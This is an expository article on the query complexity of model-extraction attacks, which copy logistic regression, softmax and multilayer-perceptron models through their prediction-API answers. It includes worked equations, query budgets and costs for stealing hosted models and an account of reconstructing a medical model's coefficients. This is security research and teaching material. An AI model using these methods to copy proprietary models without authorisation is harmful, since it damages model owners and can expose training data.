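# Query complexity of extracting multilayer perceptrons: why non-convex training defeats exact recovery

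## Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means using a machine-learning model's answers to chosen inputs to build a second model that behaves like it. The attacker never sees the numbers inside the original model. The model under attack is the target (also called the "victim" or "oracle"), the reconstruction is the copy (also called the "surrogate" or "substitute"), and each input the attacker sends is a query. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) dates the earliest work on the problem to 1991. It dates the first copies with outputs identical to the target's to 2016 for logistic regression, a model with no hidden layer, and to 2020 for neural networks with one or two hidden layers.

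A few hundred queries are usually enough to recover the exact function of a logistic regression. A network with a hidden layer takes many more, and the usual method, training a copy by gradient descent, does not guarantee an exact match. Three possible causes are easy to confuse: the network has more unknown parameters, the fitting problem is no longer convex, and the answers may hold too little information.

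### Prediction services and what they return

A prediction service hosts a trained model behind a web interface and answers queries, often for a fee. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) examined the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* and found that all four returned high-precision confidence values along with the predicted class. An attacker may want a copy of the model to avoid paying for queries or to resell it. A copy also helps with other attacks, such as finding spam that a filter will let through or inferring facts about the training data.

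How much a query reveals depends on the form of the answer. A classifier first computes one raw value per class, the logit zᵢ. A function named softmax then turns the logits into class probabilities, the scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the highest score is the label. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five kinds of answer. Suppose a photo classifier computes logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for rabbit:

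| Kind of answer | What the attacker reads |
|---|---|
| Label | cat |
| Label and score | cat, 0.705 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.705, dog 0.259 |
| Scores | cat 0.705, dog 0.259, rabbit 0.035 |
| Logits | 2, 1, −1 |

Even the full list of scores holds slightly less information than the logits, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the scores unchanged. For example, logits of 3, 2 and 0 would produce the same fourth row. The label holds far less. For a model with a single output, the attacker learns only whether that output is above zero (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024, *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*).

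The provider decides which row of the table applies to a customer. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security in hosted models, some attacks on language-model services relied on log-probabilities or on a setting that lets customers shift individual logits, and providers later restricted both features.

### Three kinds of target

Logistic regression is the simplest. For an input x with d numerical features, it takes a weighted sum and squeezes the result into a probability for one of two classes:

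p(x) = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The d weights in w and the bias b are the model's parameters. The label changes where w·x + b = 0, which is a straight line for two features and a hyperplane for more. Softmax regression extends this to c classes by giving each class i its own weights wᵢ and bias bᵢ. The logit for class i is zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ, and softmax converts the logits into scores.

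A multilayer perceptron (MLP) inserts at least one layer of non-linear units before that last step. With one hidden layer of h units, the computation is

a = g(W₁x + b₁), z = W₂a + b₂

followed by softmax. The matrix W₁ has one row of incoming weights for each hidden unit, W₂ carries the outgoing weights, and h is the hidden width. The activation g acts on each unit separately. Without it, the two layers would collapse into a single weighted sum and the model would be a softmax regression again. Common choices for g are the sigmoid σ, the hyperbolic tangent, and the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU unit outputs zero while its input is negative and passes the input through unchanged once it is positive, so the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear in x: flat facets that meet at creases.

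### Fitting a copy

The standard attack uses the target's answers as training data. The attacker picks a model form, ideally the target's own, sends n queries x₁, …, xₙ, and looks for parameters θ that make the copy's scores match the replies. Researchers often write the query budget n as α·k, a multiple α of the number k of unknown parameters.

A loss function measures the mismatch. The usual one is the cross-entropy,

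L(θ) = −(1/n) Σₘ Σᵢ yₘᵢ log pᵢ(xₘ; θ)

where yₘᵢ is the target's score for class i on the m-th query and pᵢ(xₘ; θ) is the copy's. In ordinary training the y values come from true labels; in extraction they come from the target. The loss is at its lowest possible value exactly when the copy's scores equal the target's on every query.

Gradient descent looks for that lowest value by small steps. It starts from some initial θ, often random, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the other way:

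θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

with a step size η. Stochastic gradient descent, the common variant, estimates the direction from a small random batch of queries at each step.

Whether this procedure finds the lowest value depends on the shape of the loss. A function f is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph:

f(λx + (1−λ)x′) ≤ λf(x) + (1−λ)f(x′) for every λ between 0 and 1

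A local minimum is a point that no small change improves, and a global minimum is one that no change improves. The *Convexity* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* proves that every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. If there were a lower point elsewhere, the straight line to it from the local minimum would slope downwards, and the graph could not rise above that line. A small step towards the lower point would then be an improvement, so the starting point could not have been a local minimum. The function (x−1)², for instance, has one minimum, at x = 1, and descent with a suitable step size reaches it from anywhere. A convex function can have more than one minimum, though. For example, max(|x|−1, 0) takes its lowest value everywhere from −1 to 1.

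As a non-convex contrast, the same textbook, Dive into Deep Learning, uses f(x) = x·cos(πx) on the interval from −1 to 2 in *Optimization and Deep Learning*. The curve has a shallow valley with a minimum of about −0.18 near x = −0.27 and a deep one with a minimum of about −1.05 near x = 1.09, separated by a hump near x = 0.27. Gradient descent from x = 0.5 moves right into the deep valley. From x = 0, where the slope is +1, it moves left and settles near x = −0.27, because the slope there is zero and local information doesn't reveal the lower point. The randomness of small batches can sometimes move the parameters out of such a valley, but this isn't guaranteed.

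The extraction loss is convex for softmax regression but not for an MLP. Tramèr and colleagues warn that fitting an MLP may therefore end in a local minimum whose function differs from the target's. The loss also covers only the inputs the attacker queried, so even a copy that reaches the global minimum can be wrong on other inputs.

### What counts as success

Jagielski and colleagues sort the attacker's goals by difficulty. The easiest is task accuracy, which requires the copy to give the right answer at least as often as the target does. Fidelity, here also called agreement, is harder. It requires the copy to predict the same label as the target on inputs from some stated distribution, including where the target is wrong. Functional equivalence is stricter still and requires the same output on every possible input.

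Accuracy and fidelity are different goals whenever the target makes mistakes. If the target is right on 90% of inputs, a copy that is right on every input agrees with the target on only 90%.

The meaning of "fidelity" also varies between papers. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a copy that computes the identical function, while *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) measures it by R², a statistic for how closely the copy's numerical outputs track the target's. A fidelity figure means little without knowing which inputs were used and how the outputs were compared.

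Tramèr and colleagues measure how often the target and the copy predict different labels. R_test is the disagreement rate on a held-out test set, and R_unif is the rate on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole input space (10,000 in their experiments). A low R_test is usually easier to achieve than a low R_unif, since real data tend to fill only a small part of that space. Neither rate can establish that the copy matches the target on every input. A true disagreement rate of 0.01% would fairly often produce no disagreements in 10,000 random draws, and seeing none rules out, with about 95% confidence, only rates above roughly 0.03%.

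Labels can agree while scores do not, so the same authors also report the total-variation distance between two lists of scores p and q:

½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If the copy gives the cat photo 0.605, 0.359 and 0.035, the distance from the target's scores is 0.1, although both models answer "cat".

For near-exact copies, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, introduced a measure with two dials. Models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if

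Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn from S

Here ε is the tolerated error in the output and δ is the share of inputs on which the error may be larger. Setting δ = 0 gives a worst-case bound. The definition must be looser when an attacker sees only labels, because multiplying a single-output target by a positive constant doesn't change any label. Chen and colleagues therefore compare g(x) with c·f(x) for some fixed c > 0.

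A small example shows how far these measures can diverge. Let inputs be numbers from 0 to 10, and let the label be positive when the logit is above zero. The target is a network with one ReLU unit:

f(x) = max(0, x) − 2

The copy has three extra units:

g(x) = f(x) − 8·[max(0, x−5) − 2·max(0, x−6) + max(0, x−7)]

The bracket is a triangular bump that is zero up to x = 5, rises to 1 at x = 6, and returns to zero from x = 7 onwards. Suppose the test set is 0.5, 1, 3, 4, 8 and 9. The two models give the same label, score and logit at all six points, so R_test and the total-variation distance are both 0. But at x = 6 the target's logit is 4 and the copy's is −4, and their labels differ between about 5.43 and 6.44, so R_unif would be near 10%. On the whole interval, the pair is (0, 0.2)-functionally equivalent because the outputs are identical on 80% of inputs, and also (8, 0)-functionally equivalent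 because the outputs never differ by more than 8.

Uniform sampling finds this bump easily because the input has one dimension. With more features, a bump can occupy a vanishingly small share of the input space. Jagielski and colleagues use this to construct networks with 3k hidden units. If each feature can take p values, extracting such a network takes on the order of p^k queries, even when the answers are logits. For 8-bit pixels, p is 256, so k = 3 means about 17 million queries. These networks were constructed as worst cases, and a network trained on real data need not contain such a bump.

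Gaps in the queries can also hide differences in a simpler way. If a pixel is black (zero) in every image the attacker sends, the weights on that pixel always multiply zero, so they don't affect any answer. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) includes changes to such weights among the ways different parameters can produce the same behaviour on observed data.

Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of weights are known, so no efficient method is known for all cases. Carlini and colleagues therefore estimated ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ by comparing outputs on a billion random inputs, and gave only upper bounds on ε at δ = 0.

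### Why "exact" cannot mean the same weights

Recovering the target's own weights would be a still stronger result, but no attacker can be sure of doing so from answers alone, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

Hidden units have no inherent order. Swapping two rows of W₁, along with the matching entries of b₁ and columns of W₂, leaves the network's output unchanged, whatever the activation. A layer of 20 units therefore has 20! orderings, about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, that no query can distinguish.

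ReLU units allow a second change. Because max(0, az) = a·max(0, z) for any a > 0, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a and dividing its outgoing weights by a leaves the output unchanged. For example, 3·max(0, 2x − 4) and max(0, 6x − 12) are equal for every x. The constant must be positive because a negative one would swap the inputs that turn the unit on with those that turn it off. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh units. A tanh unit permits only a sign flip. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), negating the unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged.

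So an attacker can at most recover the target's parameters up to changes that leave its function unchanged, which this literature calls exact recovery. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats parameter settings that differ only by reordering units and positive rescaling as equivalent, and examines when the function determines the parameters up to this equivalence. It often does, but *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that some ReLU networks have further symmetries, and that these networks make up a set of positive measure in parameter space. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when they compared recovered weights with the originals. They first matched up the units and rescaled each row, but for some copies this alignment failed even though the outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of inputs.

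The symmetries help make an MLP's training loss non-convex, but they barely reduce the number of unknowns an attacker must find. Rescaling removes one unknown per hidden unit. Chen and colleagues cite a network with 25,120 parameters and 32 hidden units, which leaves 25,088 unknowns.

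## Why logistic regression gives up its exact parameters

In a logistic regression, only the sigmoid stands between the weighted sum and the score, and anyone can undo the sigmoid. If the target returns p(x) = σ(w·x + b), then

log( p(x) / (1 − p(x)) ) = w·x + b

The attacker knows x and p(x), so each query gives one linear equation in the d weights and the bias, and d+1 suitable queries determine all d+1 unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues used this step as the basis for their attack on binary models.

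Suppose the target has two features, with w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. The attacker sends three queries:

| Query | Score | log(p/(1−p)) | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. The method involves no training or starting guess, but it needs precise scores. From the three-digit values in the table, the attacker would get b ≈ 0.498 and w ≈ (2.000, −0.996).

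The queries must also be linearly independent after the attacker appends a 1 to each for the bias. Queries at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) fail this test because they lie on one line. They give b = 0.5 and then w₁ + w₂ = 1 twice, which isn't enough to determine either weight. Random inputs with continuous features almost never fail, so the attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them as one batch.

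With fewer than d+1 queries, some change to the parameters always leaves every answer the same, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. In *Finite-Query Coherent Projection of Black-Box Conditional Predictions*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) proved a similar bound for a related model, in which a logistic formula predicts each of d binary variables from the others and each pair of variables shares one weight. The model has m = d(d+1)/2 parameters, or 55 for ten variables, and m linearly independent exact scores are enough to recover them. With only B < m queries, even an adaptive attacker has a worst-case expected error of at least a constant times (m − B)/(m + 2). This error is the average divergence between the probabilities of the original and reconstructed models.

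The number of queries depends on the number of features, d, not the size of the training set. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a customer could have a service train a model on a very large data set and then extract the model with d+1 predictions.

They tested the attack on six binary data sets, using models they had trained themselves. It took 41 queries on average and at most 113, for a mushroom data set with 112 features. The copy and the target predicted the same class for every test example and every uniformly drawn input, and the total-variation distance between their scores was below 10⁻⁹. The algebra also guarantees functional equivalence, up to the precision of the scores and the computer's arithmetic.

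A recent attack on a public medical model shows what happens when the scores are less precise. LORIS is a logistic regression that predicts whether cancer patients will respond to immunotherapy, and a US government website hosts it. Pareja Monturiol, Sinnot and colleagues (2026), in *Private and interpretable clinical prediction with quantum-inspired tensor train models*, reconstructed its coefficients through the web page. The page accepts only positive feature values, which rules out a query at zero, so they compared inputs x and x′ that differed in a single feature j:

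wⱼ = [ log(p(x)/(1−p(x))) − log(p(x′)/(1−p(x′))) ] / (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)

The page also rounds its probabilities, which made the recovered coefficients noisy. The researchers fed these coefficients to a classifier that predicts which groups of patients a model's developers used for training. The classifier still identified the correct group, with a score of 0.994, compared with 1.000 from the published coefficients. But it also gave a score of 0.814 to a group that the developers had held out for testing, compared with 0.0007 from the published coefficients.

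### Several classes: the logarithm of a ratio

A softmax regression with c classes has k = c(d+1) parameters. Every score contains all c logits in its denominator, so undoing a single function no longer isolates a weighted sum. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the resulting equations have no analytic solution, and they fitted a copy by minimising a loss. For softmax, however, the denominator cancels when the attacker divides one score by another:

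log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = zᵢ − zⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·x + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

For the photo classifier, the natural logarithm of the ratio between two scores equals the gap between their logits. This gap is ln(0.705/0.259) ≈ 1 for cat and dog, and ln(0.705/0.035) ≈ 3 for cat and rabbit.

This step uses standard facts. *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2018) defines the multiclass model so that each class's log-probability is linear in x, plus a term shared by all classes. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) notes that the unknown constant in a target's log-probabilities cancels when one logit is subtracted from another.

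To recover the whole model, the attacker picks one class as a reference, such as class c. For every other class i, the unknowns are the d entries of wᵢ − w_c and the number bᵢ − b_c, and d+1 independent queries determine them. The same queries work for every class because each answer includes all c scores. Adding the same vector to every wᵢ, or the same number to every bᵢ, leaves all the scores unchanged, so the attacker can set w_c and b_c to zero and still match the target on every input. The calculation requires the full list of scores, with none rounded to zero.

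So d+1 queries fix a softmax regression, however many classes it has. The budget of k queries in the 2016 experiments was c times larger:

| Data set | Classes c | Features d | k = c(d+1) | d+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10 | 64 | 650 | 65 |
| Adult (target: race) | 5 | 105 | 530 | 106 |
| GSS Survey | 3 | 101 | 306 | 102 |
| Steak Survey | 5 | 40 | 205 | 41 |
| 5-Class | 5 | 20 | 105 | 21 |
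| Iris | 3 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Blobs | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

The average is 260 queries in the k column and 49 in the last.

The shortcut fails for one-vs-rest models, the other common way to handle several classes. Their developers train a separate binary logistic regression for each class. Tom (2019), in *Probabilities for LogisticRegression and LDA*, a discussion among users of the software library scikit-learn, explains that the separate probabilities don't add up to one, so the software divides each by their total:

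pᵢ = σ(zᵢ) / Σⱼ σ(zⱼ)

The total still cancels in a ratio, but the sigmoids remain:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = log(1 + e^(−zⱼ)) − log(1 + e^(−zᵢ))

When each class probability is a sigmoid divided by the sum of all the sigmoids, the equations aren't linear in the logits, and therefore not in the parameters. The attacker can't invert each sigmoid separately because the sum is unknown and changes from query to query. Each query still gives c−1 independent equations, where c is the number of classes. The Adult model has 530 unknowns and five classes, so by this count the attacker needs at least 133 queries, and must then solve the equations by numerical search.

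### What the convex fit guarantees

Tramèr and colleagues used such a search for both kinds of multiclass model. They added a regularisation term to the loss, which penalises large parameters. A common form is

L(θ) + (r/2)·‖θ‖²

where r sets the strength of the penalty. If L is convex, the sum is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount r in every direction. It then has exactly one minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable step size approaches that minimum from any starting point. The attacker can even tell how close the search has come, because the distance to the minimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by r.

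Without the penalty, the softmax loss is convex but has flat directions, such as adding the same vector to every wᵢ, so many parameter settings minimize it. If the queries include d+1 independent ones, all of these settings compute the target's function, and it doesn't matter which one the search finds. With fewer, some of them differ from the target on unqueried inputs. The penalty then selects the setting with the smallest parameters, which need not be the target's.

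The penalty also moves the minimum slightly. For example, if the target is σ(2x), with one weight and no bias, a single query at x = 1 returns 0.881. Fitting without a penalty gives a weight of exactly 2. With r = 0.01 the fitted weight is about 1.84, and with r = 0.0001 it is about 1.998. An attacker who wants near-exact scores must keep the penalty small or remove it at the end. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* applies a squared penalty by default, so the attacker has to change that setting. A penalty used to train the target doesn't hinder the attacker, who copies the resulting weights.

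In Tramèr and colleagues' 2016 experiments, k queries were enough for every multiclass data set. Target and copy agreed on all tested inputs, and the total-variation distance was below 10⁻⁷, so any distortion from the penalty was tiny. With half as many queries (265) on the Adult data, the softmax copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.75% of uniformly sampled ones. Since 106 independent queries determine the function, the remaining disagreement probably came from the fitting rather than a lack of information. An MLP trained on the same data still showed some disagreement at five queries per unknown.

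Tramèr and colleagues state the convexity guarantee for multiclass regression in general, but it doesn't hold for a cross-entropy fit of normalised one-vs-rest scores. Suppose there are two classes, the target's scores are 0.5 and 0.5, and the copy's second logit is 0. As the copy's first logit grows from 0 without limit, the loss rises from 0.693 but never passes 0.752. A convex function can't level off once it has begun to rise, so this loss isn't convex, and adding a light penalty doesn't remove all of its downward curvature. The one-vs-rest copy of the Adult model still reached full agreement on the tested inputs with 530 queries, but without convexity nothing guaranteed this in advance.

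### The attack on Amazon's service

Tramèr and colleagues also attacked models they had trained on Amazon's prediction service, which at the time used logistic regression for classification and didn't let customers download their models. For the model trained on the Digits dataset, they turned off an optional processing step and used 650 queries to produce a copy that showed no disagreements with the original. The attack took 70 seconds and cost $0.07.

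Before applying the weights, the service by default turned each category into a separate 0-or-1 feature and split numerical features into bins, each with its own weight. The attackers first had to find the bin boundaries, so they varied one feature at a time and searched for the values at which the score jumped. They could then apply the same transformation themselves and solve for the weights. The service made this easier by accepting incomplete inputs. It set everything derived from a missing feature to zero, so a query with one feature filled in gave an equation with only one unknown weight besides the bias.

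The largest of these attacks, on a two-class model of the Adult data, took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. The copies again matched the targets on every tested input. These figures come from a 2016 service, but the same equations apply to any logistic regression that returns precise scores.

### When one answer reveals the whole boundary

The limit of d+1 queries assumes that each answer contributes one equation per unknown weight vector. Some services also return explanations, which can reveal more. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, such as the extra income that would have secured a loan. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that, for some ways of measuring the size of a change, a single counterfactual determines a linear classifier's boundary, regardless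 of the number of features.

Under straight-line distance, the line from a query to the nearest point on the boundary is parallel to w. In the two-feature example, the boundary is 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5 = 0, and a counterfactual query at (0, 0) returns (−0.2, 0.1). The step from the query to this point is a multiple of (2, −1), which gives the direction of w up to its sign. The returned point also lies on the boundary, which fixes the bias relative to the weights. The same holds for every distance measure that is differentiable away from zero.

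The boundary alone doesn't determine the scores, because multiplying w and b by 10 would make the scores much steeper without moving the boundary. An ordinary query at (0, 0) returns a score of 0.622, so the logit there is 0.5, which fixes both the scale and the sign. A counterfactual and a score are therefore enough to recover the whole logistic regression. This is consistent with the counting rule, since the counterfactual supplies d numbers and the score supplies one more.

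Each answer reveals less under other distance measures. If the service sums the absolute changes to all the features, the nearest counterfactual usually changes only the feature with the largest weight. From (0, 0) the answer would be (−0.25, 0), which is on the boundary but does not give the exact value of w₂. For this measure, and for one that counts only the largest change to any feature, Otto and colleagues give an algorithm that normally takes d+1 counterfactual queries, but can take up to 2d−1 if the first inputs lie on the boundary.

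A service can also return robust counterfactuals, which stay on the other side of the boundary even after a small disturbance. The attacker must then pair each counterfactual with a label query, and the proof assumes the attacker knows the size of the disturbance. All these results require exact counterfactuals and features that can take any real value. Services often compute counterfactuals by approximate methods, and some features, such as a person's age, can't be changed at will. Otto and colleagues leave both cases open.

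## Hidden width, unknown parameters and query budgets

A network with one hidden layer has two sets of weights and two sets of biases. With d features, h hidden units and c classes, the hidden layer has dh weights and h biases, and the output layer has hc weights and c biases. The number of unknown parameters is therefore

k = dh + h + hc + c = h(d + c + 1) + c

Tramèr and colleagues attacked a network of this kind in 2016. They trained it to predict race from the Adult data. It had 105 features, five classes and 20 hidden units, so k = 20 × 111 + 5 = 2,225, compared with 530 for a softmax regression on the same data. The weights from the features to the hidden units make up 2,100 of the 2,225.

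Each extra hidden unit adds d + c + 1 parameters, or 111 for the Adult data, so k grows in proportion to the width. A second hidden layer changes this. If both layers have h units, every unit in the second layer needs a weight for every unit in the first, plus a bias, which adds h² + h parameters. For the Adult features and classes, the totals are:

| Hidden width h | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers of width h |
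|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,225 | 2,645 |
| 100 | 11,105 | 21,205 |
| 500 | 55,505 | 306,005 |

Going from 100 units to 500 multiplies the first total by five and the second by more than 14.

A network with one hidden layer can have fewer unknown parameters than a softmax regression if it is narrow and there are many classes. When there are many features, the network has roughly h/c times as many parameters, where h is the number of hidden units and c is the number of classes. On the Digits data, with 64 features and ten classes, a network with five hidden units would have 385 parameters, compared with 650 for the softmax regression, but its loss would still be non-convex.

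A model with many unknown parameters is not always hard to copy. Tramèr and colleagues also extracted a softmax model that recognises 40 people from photographs of 10,304 pixels. It has 412,160 parameters, about 185 times as many as the Adult network. They sent 41,216 queries, one for every ten unknowns, and fitted a copy by gradient descent. The total-variation distance between the two models' scores was on the order of 10⁻³. Each answer contained 40 scores, so 10,305 independent queries are enough to determine a softmax regression with this many features, although they called the system under-determined. The fit took ten hours, so the size of the model did add to the computation.

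### The 2016 experiment

For the Adult network, Tramèr and colleagues trained the target on 70% of the records and kept the rest for testing. As with logistic regression, they chose all the queries in advance, and they used all five scores from each answer. They then fitted the copy by stochastic gradient descent for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through all the queries and answers).

For a linear system, an attacker knows in advance how many independent queries are enough. Here the equations are non-linear, so the researchers tried several budgets of the form α·k:

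| Queries | α | Agreement on test records | Agreement on uniform inputs | Fitting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% | 155 s |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% | 168 s |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% | 195 s |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% | 89 s |

On 10,000 uniformly drawn inputs, these percentages correspond to about 568, 277, 18 and 1 disagreements. Doubling the budget from half a query to one query per unknown roughly halved the disagreements, and doubling it again cut them by a factor of about 15.

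At the three smaller budgets, the copy agreed with the target more often on test records than on uniform inputs. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in softmax copies trained on labels alone. They suggested that test records tend to lie far from class boundaries, where a small error in the scores doesn't change the label. At 11,125 queries the order reversed, but only slightly, with the copy and target disagreeing on about six test records and one uniform input.

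The fit with the largest query budget was also the fastest, converging after 490 epochs. The paper doesn't report convergence for the other three, so gradient descent may still have been improving those copies when it reached the 1,000-epoch limit.

The softmax copies took about three seconds to fit and matched the target on every tested input with one query per unknown. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of convexity, because the network had about four times as many unknowns and Tramèr and colleagues fitted the softmax models with a different algorithm, BFGS. BFGS estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients and usually needs far fewer steps than plain gradient descent.

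They repeated the network attack on all seven of their data sets with more than two classes, again with 20 hidden units. With 5,410 queries on average, the copies agreed with the targets on more than 99.9% of inputs, and with 54,100 on average they agreed on every input tested. The formula for k shows how these averages relate to the size of the networks:

| Data set | Features d | Classes c | Unknowns k | 5k | 50k |
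|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (target: race) | 105 | 5 | 2,225 | 11,125 | 111,250 |
| GSS Survey | 101 | 3 | 2,103 | 10,515 | 105,150 |
| Digits | 64 | 10 | 1,510 | 7,550 | 75,500 |
| Steak Survey | 40 | 5 | 925 | 4,625 | 46,250 |
| 5-Class | 20 | 5 | 525 | 2,625 | 26,250 |
| Iris | 4 | 3 | 163 | 815 | 8,150 |
| Blobs | 2 | 3 | 123 | 615 | 6,150 |
| Average | | | 1,082 | 5,410 | 54,100 |

The two reported average query counts are exactly 5 and 50 times the average number of unknowns. So near-complete agreement took about 5 queries per unknown, and agreement on all tested inputs took at most 50. With labels alone, agreement was lower even at 100 queries per unknown.

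These budgets were affordable. At the time, Google let its customers sell predictions from their models for as little as $0.50 per 1,000. At that price, 11,125 queries would have cost $5.56 and 111,250 about $56.

The experiments don't show how the required budget changes with width. The number of unknowns varied from 123 to 2,225, but only because the data sets had different numbers of features and classes. If five queries per unknown were also enough at a width of 500, the Adult network would need 277,525 queries, but no experiment tested a target with more than 20 hidden units.

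### What 100% agreement rules out

If the target and the copy disagree on a share p of all inputs, the probability of seeing no disagreement in n random draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−pn). This falls below 5% once pn exceeds 3, so n draws without a disagreement rule out disagreement rates above 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). For the 10,000 uniform inputs, the limit is 0.03%.

Together, the seven data sets give a tighter limit. If each copy passed 10,000 draws, the average disagreement rate across the seven is below about 0.004%, with 95% confidence.

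This limit applies to labels on uniformly drawn inputs. Tramèr and colleagues gave no total-variation distance for the network copies, whose scores could differ noticeably without changing any of the tested labels.

### More equations than unknowns

Tramèr and colleagues counted five equations per query for the Adult models, one for each score. The five scores add up to one, so the fifth follows from the other four, and each query gives c − 1 = 4 independent numbers. Even the smallest budget therefore gave 4,448 equations for 2,225 unknowns:

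| Queries | Equations | Equations per unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 4,448 | 2 |
| 2,225 | 8,900 | 4 |
| 4,450 | 17,800 | 8 |
| 11,125 | 44,500 | 20 |

As in softmax regression, the attacker can set the output weights and bias of one class to zero and still match every score. This removes 21 unknowns and leaves 2,204. By this count, 551 queries would be enough, which is about half the smallest budget.

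A shortage of equations doesn't by itself explain why the network copies were inexact. Among copies of models trained on the Adult data, the softmax copy had four equations per unknown and matched its target on every tested input. The network copy had the same ratio at 2,225 queries but disagreed with its target on almost 3% of uniform inputs.

### Why extra equations do not prove a unique solution

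More than one function can fit the answers even when there are more equations than unknowns. Some equations may be redundant, and some weights may not affect any answer, such as the weights on a feature that is zero in every query.

An attacker can check for this kind of gap by computing how much each answer would change if each parameter changed slightly. These derivatives form a matrix with one row per equation and one column per unknown. If the columns are linearly independent, every small change to the parameters alters at least one answer to first order. For the Adult network with 1,112 queries, the matrix has 4,448 rows and 2,204 columns, so its rank must be 2,204 for the columns to be independent. In *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022) developed tests of this type for ReLU networks. They first fix some weights so that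 units cannot be rescaled, then compute the rank numerically.

The rank test is local: it can show that no nearby parameter setting gives the same answers, but a distant one still might. Consider a network with two tanh units and a single unknown, b:

f(x) = tanh(x − b + 1) − tanh(x − b − 1)

Its output is a smooth bump centred at x = b. A query at x = 0 returns 0.233 if b = 2, and no nearby value of b gives the same answer. But b = −2 also gives 0.233, because its bump is equally far from x = 0 on the other side. One equation in one unknown therefore determines b locally but not globally. A second query at x = 1 separates the two functions, returning 0.964 for b = 2 and 0.035 for b = −2.

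Sontag proved in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* that 2r + 1 queries are enough to rule out such distant alternatives for a model with r parameters. Almost every random choice of that many queries separates every pair of parameter settings that compute different functions. Sontag was interested in experiments that measure the constants of biochemical systems, but the theorem also covers a network that returns exact answers, provided its output is an analytic function of the inputs and parameters. This means that a convergent power series describes the output around every point, as is the case for networks with sigmoid or tanh units.

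The proof counts dimensions. If each query has m features, a set of q queries has qm coordinates. Two networks that compute different functions can agree only on a set of inputs with at most m − 1 dimensions, so the sets of q queries that fail to separate them form a space of at most q(m − 1) dimensions. Describing a pair of networks with r parameters each takes 2r numbers, so the query sets that fail for at least one such pair form a space of at most q(m − 1) + 2r dimensions. This is less than qm when q is greater than 2r, so a random set of q queries almost always separates every pair of networks that compute different functions.

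Near a typical parameter setting, r suitably chosen queries are enough. Sontag also constructed, for every r, a model for which no set of 2r queries works, so the general bound can't be lowered, though a particular network may need far fewer queries.

### Applying the bound to the Adult network

With 2,204 unknowns, the theorem requires 4,409 queries, slightly fewer than the 2016 experiment's third budget of 4,450. If the theorem's conditions held, a copy with 20 hidden units that matched all 4,450 answers exactly would have computed the target's function. The actual copy disagreed with the target on 0.18% of uniform inputs, so it can't have matched every answer exactly. The same reasoning applies to the copy from 11,125 queries, which had one disagreement in 10,000.

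Sontag's conditions don't hold perfectly. He assumes that inputs vary continuously, but many of the Adult features are categories coded as zeros and ones. He also assumes exact answers and gives no minimum for how much two different functions must disagree on the queries. Two networks could differ noticeably on some inputs and still give almost the same scores on all 4,450 queries, which would make the right one hard to find in practice.

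The two smaller budgets are below 4,409 queries, so the theorem doesn't rule out that they provide too little information. However, it counts only one number per query, and the Adult network returns four. Sontag notes that with p independent outputs, 2r/p + 1 queries would be enough, or 1,103 for this network. But the outputs must be independent in a strong sense. If two networks differ only in the weights leading to one class, any input that gives that class the same logit in both networks makes all five scores match, so a query imposes one condition on such a pair rather than four. The Adult network may need well under 4,409 queries, but the 2r/p + 1 formula doesn't prove it.

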